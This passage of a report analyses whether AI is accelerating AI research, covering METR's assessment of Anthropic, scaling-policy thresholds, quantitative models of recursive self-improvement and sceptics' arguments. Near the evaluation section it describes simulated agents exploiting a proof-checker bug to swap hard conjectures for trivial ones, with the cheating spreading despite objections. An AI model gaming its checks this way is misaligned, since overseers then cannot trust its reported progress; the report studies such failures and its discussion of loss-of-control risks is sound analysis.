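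Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and so increase the risks that METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a training method secret, but a less convincing one for keeping the evidence from everyone outside the two organisations, because a government body or a second group of assessors could examine it without publishing it.

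### What a doubling would require

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, tried to reconcile the twofold acceleration with the staff's twelvefold one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra first separates two sources of progress. A laboratory can train its models with more computing power, or it can find methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI mainly speeds up the search for better methods. If overall progress is twice as fast while computing power grows at the same rate as before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra estimates that the speedup is two to three times.

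Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that this and human labour matter about equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods:

2² = 4 and 3² = 9.

AI would therefore have to make the researchers four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. That is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, though she calls the calculation very uncertain.

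The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but both are weak. If experiments depend more on computing power than Cotra assumes, the required gain in labour would be even larger, and the staff's answers would look too low instead of about right.

The same reasoning also works in the other direction, starting from Kwa's result. If coding agents doubled the researchers' output, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (roughly the square root of 2). Since better methods normally account for between half and two-thirds of progress, overall progress would be only 20% to 30% faster. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company can therefore merge eight times as much code, get twice as much work from each researcher and still improve its models only slightly faster. For METR's higher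 estimate to be right, AI must help with much more than coding, or have become considerably more useful since the spring.

### The company's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the risks the company will watch for as its models become more capable. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other resources.

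In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

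METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. In early November, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus, which describes the company's business and risks to investors, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days later, Cotra wrote that, based on METR's assessment, the company appeared to have met it already. She had not seen the unredacted report and was not writing on METR's behalf.

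METR's evidence is compatible with both statements. Its central estimate is 1.9, and its confidence interval extends well above and well below 2. METR also compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference. If the average pace was 10 points a year but the company had once sustained 12, a recent pace of 19 would be only 1.6 times the one the policy refers to. But Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code during 2025, and if that raised the earlier pace, METR's comparison understates what AI has added.

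The policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed, which favours Cotra's reading. A company that thinks it may meet the condition very soon is therefore close to meeting it already. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

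Anthropic had a financial reason to seem close to something extraordinary. KSL reported that the company's share sale, planned for later in November, could be the largest ever. The claim that Claude is speeding up the development of its successors alarms people who fear a loss of control, but it may also persuade investors that Anthropic will stay ahead.

Critics had raised this suspicion months before the sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether *When AI builds itself* was "marketing hype", and pointed out that faster development needs much more computing power before anyone risks losing control. saanyaojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, describes the sceptics' view as "safety theater", in which a company makes its market look enormous by warning of the most extreme future.

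The motive to impress investors is real, but it does not explain the August risk report well. A company with that aim would hardly have told the public that the acceleration was below a factor of 2 while privately thinking it might be higher. METR criticised Anthropic for making the acceleration look too small. Hype about danger would also be odd in a prospectus, where companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits if those risks materialise.

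Anthropic also has a reason to understate its models' abilities, because admitting that it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy could bring demands for stricter precautions or slower development. Its interests alone therefore do not show whether it has exaggerated. Outside evidence is more useful, and METR provided some, although Anthropic had invited the assessors, supplied their data and decided what they could publish.

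### OpenAI's research intern and an independent test

OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own work. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. People direct the system and still decide the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning.

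OpenAI's claim is about what a system can do, while Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's work Claude leads, so one figure can't be converted into the other. At both companies, people choose the problems and AI carries out much of the work.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this division of labour independently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' research and rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

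Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers could not test Anthropic's unreleased models. The researchers may also have judged the agents against their own way of answering the question. Still, the result fits Anthropic's evidence that Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at deciding what to investigate. The agents that reached 97% in Anthropic's safety experiment had a score to measure their progress, whereas those in Kirgis and colleagues' test had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

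### How far the loop has closed

Claude helps build its successors by writing code, running experiments and repairing training jobs. People at Anthropic combine this work with their own to train a new model. Claude does not decide to build the model or carry out the whole project itself. It differs from AutoML's controller because its successor, a better Claude, can do the same work for the model after it.

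People set the company's goals and make the final decisions, but Claude increasingly helps judge the results. Claude models decided whether coding sessions had succeeded, whether Claude or a researcher had chosen the better next step, and how much research Claude had led. They also review code before it enters the codebase. If a Claude model consistently missed a certain kind of mistake, this could affect both the work and how it is measured. METR's assessment is valuable partly because it does not rely only on Claude's judgements.

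Anthropic's case offers better evidence than any of the earlier ones that one gain helps to produce the next. Anthropic's models contribute to their successors, the successors are more useful to researchers, and progress has sped up. Sunehag's test also depends on how much work each improvement takes, and here the answer is different for human work than for machine work.

Anthropic probably passes the test for human work. If METR is right that progress has roughly doubled and that AI caused most of the change, each hour of a researcher's time now produces more progress than it did a year ago. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it passes for machine work. The agents that write code and run experiments use computing power separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as a cause. METR saw how much Anthropic spent on those agents, but the public version of its assessment does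 not give the amounts. If the company now uses many times as much computation for each improvement, it resembles Project C, which sped up only because the laboratory kept adding computers. METR did not settle whether such an acceleration could sustain itself without more people or more computers. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

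Claude can also complete longer tasks. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later Opus 4.6 could complete ones that take about twelve hours. These tasks are of a familiar kind, though, and Claude could already write, translate and answer questions on most subjects before it did much research on its successors, because it was trained on a vast amount of human writing. That research has probably brought new abilities sooner, but no published measure separates the abilities it added from those that Anthropic's staff and larger training runs would have produced anyway.

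## Would a loop of self-improvement end in general intelligence?

Anthropic's models help build their successors, and the company's progress has sped up. Many people conclude that such a loop will end in artificial general intelligence if it runs long enough. This conclusion combines the claim that the loop makes AI progress faster with the claim that it widens the range of things AI can do. Either could be true without the other. A chess program could improve itself faster and faster and still only play chess. A laboratory could also make its models a little broader every year without speeding up.

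### I. J. Good's argument

People usually cite the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay that most writers date to 1965. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that people would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought. His argument has five steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
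2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that he left step 4 unstated.

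Step 3 is stronger than it looks. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. But the step can repeat only if each new machine is better than the last at designing machines, not just at something else, such as physics or poetry.

Step 5 is weaker. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue against Good that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop hits a bottleneck. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, the fourth is 2.5% better than the third, and so on. The improvements never end, but no machine is more than about 21% better than the first.

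Good assumes generality in step 1 of his argument, where he defines the machine as one that already beats everyone at every intellectual activity. He then argues that an explosion would follow. The argument does not apply to a system that is superb at one intellectual activity and poor at the rest, so it gives no reason to expect that a narrow system would become general by improving itself.

The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have defended the idea of an intelligence explosion at length. The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the idea but acknowledges that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse it.

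### A model of the speed of the loop

Let R be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let S be the quality of the software, meaning how much useful work it does on a fixed set of computers. Suppose that

S = R^r,

where r measures how well research pays. If r is 1, doubling the accumulated research doubles the quality. If r is below 1, doubling the quality takes more than twice the research, because ideas get harder to find.

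Now suppose that AI does the research, so software that is twice as good supplies research effort twice as fast. To double S, the accumulated research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the rate at which the software supplies it only doubles. Each doubling of S therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The factor is 0.89 when r is 1.2, and 1.35 when r is 0.7. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go as follows.

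| Doubling of S | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 12 months | 16.2 months |
| Third | 9.5 months | 12 months | 21.7 months |
| Tenth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 174 months |
| All ten together | 6.3 years | 10 years | 53.5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in every column, but the loop speeds up only if r is above 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about nine years. No physical system can do that, so the model must fail before then. If r is 0.7, improvement continues forever but keeps slowing down, as it would have in Project C if the laboratory had not added computers.

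The two outcomes look similar at first. After two doublings, the fast project has taken 23 months and the slow one 28, so an outside observer with imperfect measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues ask where real AI research falls. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

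return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research corresponds to r in the simple model. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given result takes less computing power, has roughly tripled each year, and so have the people and computers used in research. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of these inputs gives a return of about 1.

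The other two quantities measure how far improvements in software lead to more research, where the simple model assumed they carried over fully. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability by scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that multiplying effective computing power by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score. For the whole product to exceed 1, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

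The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity in March. Spread over those 16 points, that gain comes to 9% per point, and even that is very likely too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

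At 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.56. If the numbers of people and computers stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the one before, much as in the right-hand column of the table.

This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper lists one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. If research inputs still triple each year, that estimate raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. If research inputs have grown faster than the paper assumes, the threshold rises instead, to about 23% with fivefold annual growth. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so faster growth is quite possible.

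The productivity figure may also be out of date. By October, the estimate by Anthropic's staff had reached twelvefold, double their estimate for an earlier model. That doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored no more than five points higher and if the staff's answers reflected the company's whole research output, though METR doubted that they did.

The condition also leaves out money. A better AI earns more, and its owner can spend the revenue on chips and data for the next one. Progress could accelerate through this economic loop even if better software alone would not sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to be slower. It would depend on investors, chip factories and power stations as well as on AI.

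### A reproduction number for AI

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same balance with a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

R_AI = χa / σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next when R_AI is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

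Suppose a new model could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit reached the next model, and the next step was 8% harder. Then R_AI would be 0.6 × 10/8 = 0.75. If the laboratory improved its testing and review so that 90% of the benefit reached the next model, R_AI would rise to about 1.13, even though the new model was no more intelligent.

In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing R_AI. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop amplifies itself, and METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled is compatible with an R_AI below 1. R_AI could also pass 1 at a laboratory before anyone noticed, because the acceleration starts slowly.

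The time between generations also limits the speed of growth. If R_AI is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to reach a new model, its effect cannot grow faster than 1.5-fold every six months, however many computers the laboratory has. Research may also become hard enough to push R_AI back below 1, which would end the growth.

Laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose two companies each have a value of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 by learning about the other's improvements. The value for the pair is 1.1. Measurements inside one company could miss this effect.

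### Computing power, experiments and harder ideas

Researchers need computers to test ideas as well as to run AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million AI systems doing research on the same shared chips would spend much of their time waiting for results.

The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments and better software gets more out of each chip. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that this reply tends to combine. AI can take over more kinds of research task, or it can do its existing tasks with less computing power. The second effect lets the same chips do more work, but if people still have to do a quarter of the tasks, those tasks take as long as before.

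How well extra thought can replace experiments is unknown, and one attempt to measure it was inconclusive. Some improvements also pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more computers.

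Experiments also take time. If a training run lasts three months and each depends on the results of the last, a laboratory can complete only four a year, whether people or AI systems design them. It can save time by running small experiments in parallel or by using simulations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, accepts that this helps but expects that digital researchers will still have to wait for larger and larger experiments. Work that involves the physical world, such as making better chips, is even harder to speed up.

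The best-documented limit is that research gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that training that many more people takes years, whereas a company could start 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours or weeks. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, then after a little over a year, running 18 times as many copies would cost no more than running the original number did at the start.

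That reply shows that research effort can jump, but acceleration lasts only if effort keeps growing faster than the difficulty does. The tenfold growth also depends largely on hardware. Each year, chips improve 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold, which multiply to roughly tenfold. Better algorithms alone would take more than two and a half years to support 18 times as many researchers.

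### Why a faster loop need not be a broader one

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the writer Eryk Salvaggio reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Patel expects this to produce AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. The models of speed cannot support the claim about every field, which needs a separate argument about breadth.

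One argument that self-improvement would lead to general intelligence is that AI research is itself a broad job. Researchers read other people's work, form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results, allocate computing power and explain themselves to colleagues. At a workshop that CSET held in July 2025, some participants thought it self-evident that an AI able to do all this would also succeed at many other jobs. Others thought it would need costly data and further training for each new field. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research but much less about running a hospital, for example.

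The argument is convincing only if one AI does the whole job of AI research. Claude became useful to Anthropic by writing code and running experiments while people chose most of the goals. A system could greatly speed up AI research this way without the judgement that research and other professions both require.

Another argument is that the designer of a general AI need not be generally intelligent itself. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed "AI-generating algorithms" that learn how to produce general AI. They would need to find network architectures and learning algorithms, and generate good environments to learn in. Clune's precedent is Darwinian evolution, a simple, unintelligent process that produced human intelligence.

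Evolution shows that a process without general intelligence can produce it. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and living things kept creating new problems for each other. Machine searches so far have had far less variety. AutoML searched for architectures, AutoML-Zero searched for learning algorithms, and Absolute Zero generated its own practice problems. In all three, people specified the kind of task, and the systems improved only at it or at similar tasks. Clune claimed only that his approach might produce general AI first, and thought that people designing AI part by part might do so instead.

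In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how, as an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The AI did so after a single prompt, and later tried improvements with some success. The new model was far less capable than the AI that made it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power was available. Conitzer concludes that the AI can carry out many of the necessary steps by itself, but that it is unclear whether it could create a significantly more capable successor alone.

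Anthropic's loop differs from the machine searches because its product, a new Claude, is already broad. But Claude's abilities may not all improve at a similar rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into the loop, so the condition they give for algorithmic progress to accelerate includes no measure of breadth. AI could keep getting better at making training more efficient while its ability to manage a business or judge an essay improved slowly.

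Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in the near term is more likely to be narrow, concentrated in software, games, mathematics and other work that computers can check. They say it might spread if a system that improves algorithms to raise benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help AI in fields where data are scarce. This is probably the most plausible route from a narrow loop to a general system, but such a learning method may not exist.

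### The problem of testing for generality

A loop meant to produce general intelligence needs a way to measure progress towards it. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to build a practical test that measures general intelligence beyond the human level and gives quick, detailed feedback. Without one, a loop may stall or improve the score in ways nobody wanted.

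This can happen even in mathematics, where checking is comparatively easy. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating.

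Laboratories could use AI to write new tests faster than systems master them, or they could set open-ended goals such as scientific progress. The automatic tests would still have to measure general ability rather than a collection of separate skills. Scientific progress is harder to fake, but its feedback is slow and sparse, which would slow the loop. People can also judge work that no program can score, but waiting for their judgments would slow the loop too.

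### AGI first, recursion afterwards

Like Good, Genewein and colleagues put AGI before the intelligence explosion. They define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a problem with the technology of 2010. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: recursive improvement, more computing power, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of cooperating AIs. On this view, the self-improvement loop does not have to create generality, because it starts with a general system.

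Weak loops of self-improvement, such as architecture search and AI-assisted chip design, already exist without AGI. Systems that fall short of AGI may also help researchers find what is missing, such as the ability to keep learning after training. In Burtsev's model, the threshold at which a loop starts to amplify itself does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence, so a loop could cross it before AGI, after it or never.

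Genewein and colleagues also discuss a possible limit on breadth that they call the abstraction barrier. They think a model trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism, which people developed over centuries of observing and testing the physical world. If current models can only recombine human concepts, feeding them their own output in a loop may make them faster but not more original.

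The same report cites recent mathematical work by AI, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow. These results weaken the idea that AI only repeats what people know, but a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. The barrier may also matter less than it seems for AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it, since the median person does not invent calculus either.

### The sceptics

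The AI researcher François Chollet published the best-known attack on the intelligence explosion in 2017. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary, which begins by denying that general intelligence exists. Chollet argued that a brain works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought a better brain alone would achieve little because the environment is now the bottleneck. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expected AI to keep advancing at a linear pace, as other sciences do.

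Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats brute-force search when problems are random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that this is trivial and supports no useful conclusion about intelligence. The problems people care about have patterns, and a system that exploits those patterns may be good at many of them.

Later results have weakened Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence. A single language model can now write, program, translate and do mathematics, so one system can be useful in many situations even if it isn't good at all of them. His claim that progress is linear also looks doubtful. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", pointed to the fast progress of Go programs that year. He did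 not consider them self-improving AI in his sense, so his example also shows that progress can be rapid without such a loop. METR's estimate for Anthropic is more direct evidence of acceleration, though only for tasks with checkable answers.

Chollet's point about the environment has held up better. The 2026 papers describe much the same limits when they discuss experiments, chips and data as bottlenecks, and they make it possible to ask how much each one matters.

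Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues describe this as the possibility that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. CSET adapted two scenarios for automated research from Kapoor. In one, the tasks AI cannot do hold back all the others. In the other, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

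Anthropic's experience partly supports the idea that tasks hold each other back, since human review became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code. But if METR is right, the company's overall pace still roughly doubled, so such bottlenecks have not prevented a large speedup. Claude has also improved at choosing the next step in a research project, which might have seemed safe from automation a few years ago. The idea that new work for humans will keep appearing is harder to test, because the next kind of work may not exist yet.

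Salvaggio makes the strongest case against assuming that faster progress will lead to broader abilities. He attributes much of AI's recent progress to training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and argues that success at those does not imply progress in the other abilities self-improvement would need. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes noise. Agents that all run on the same model tend to converge on the same ideas, so he thinks a loop also needs a source of variety.

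The Darwin Gödel Machine supports Salvaggio's point about variety, since it made hardly any progress without its archive of different agents. But it also shows that engineers can supply variety on purpose. The microphone comparison fits self-play on unchecked answers better than it fits Anthropic, where people, experiments and new data keep bringing in outside information. Salvaggio also relies on Kirgis and colleagues' test of AI agents as researchers, but that test covered only two projects and cannot establish a lasting limit.

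### Why experts read the same evidence differently

CSET found that participants in its workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. In Kapoor's two pictures, people remain central to research. In a third, AI first makes research 20% more productive, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times as productive, and progress is so fast that it overcomes each bottleneck. The fourth begins the same way, but each improvement in AI takes more effort than the previous one made available, so AI's abilities level off even though research becomes highly automated.

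These pictures can all fit the same observation. At the time of the workshop, leading models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected an explosion could blame poor software tools and predict that the models would soon catch up. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. AI may soon take over the rest, or it may stop once it has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and check.

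Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August could not settle whether self-improvement would lead to general intelligence, even if the measurement were perfect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the danger of AI seriously, warns that AI doing more of the research does not demonstrate a sustained loop of self-improvement, and that improving one component of a system may not improve its general ability to do research.

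Experts also differ about what a successful loop would produce. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Suggestions ranged from fixing computer security to preventing the resulting AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He realised that some people imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that still worked mainly through computers, while others imagined AI that ran factories and robots, or AI whose way of thinking no person could follow.

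Better measurements could narrow the disagreement about breadth. CSET suggests tracking whether models learn new tasks from less data as AI research becomes more automated. If a model built largely by AI needed as many examples as its predecessor to learn an unfamiliar job, such as scheduling hospital staff, the loop would be producing better AI researchers without making it easier to move into other fields. The case that the loop leads towards general intelligence would be much stronger if the model needed far fewer examples across many jobs that nobody had prepared it for.
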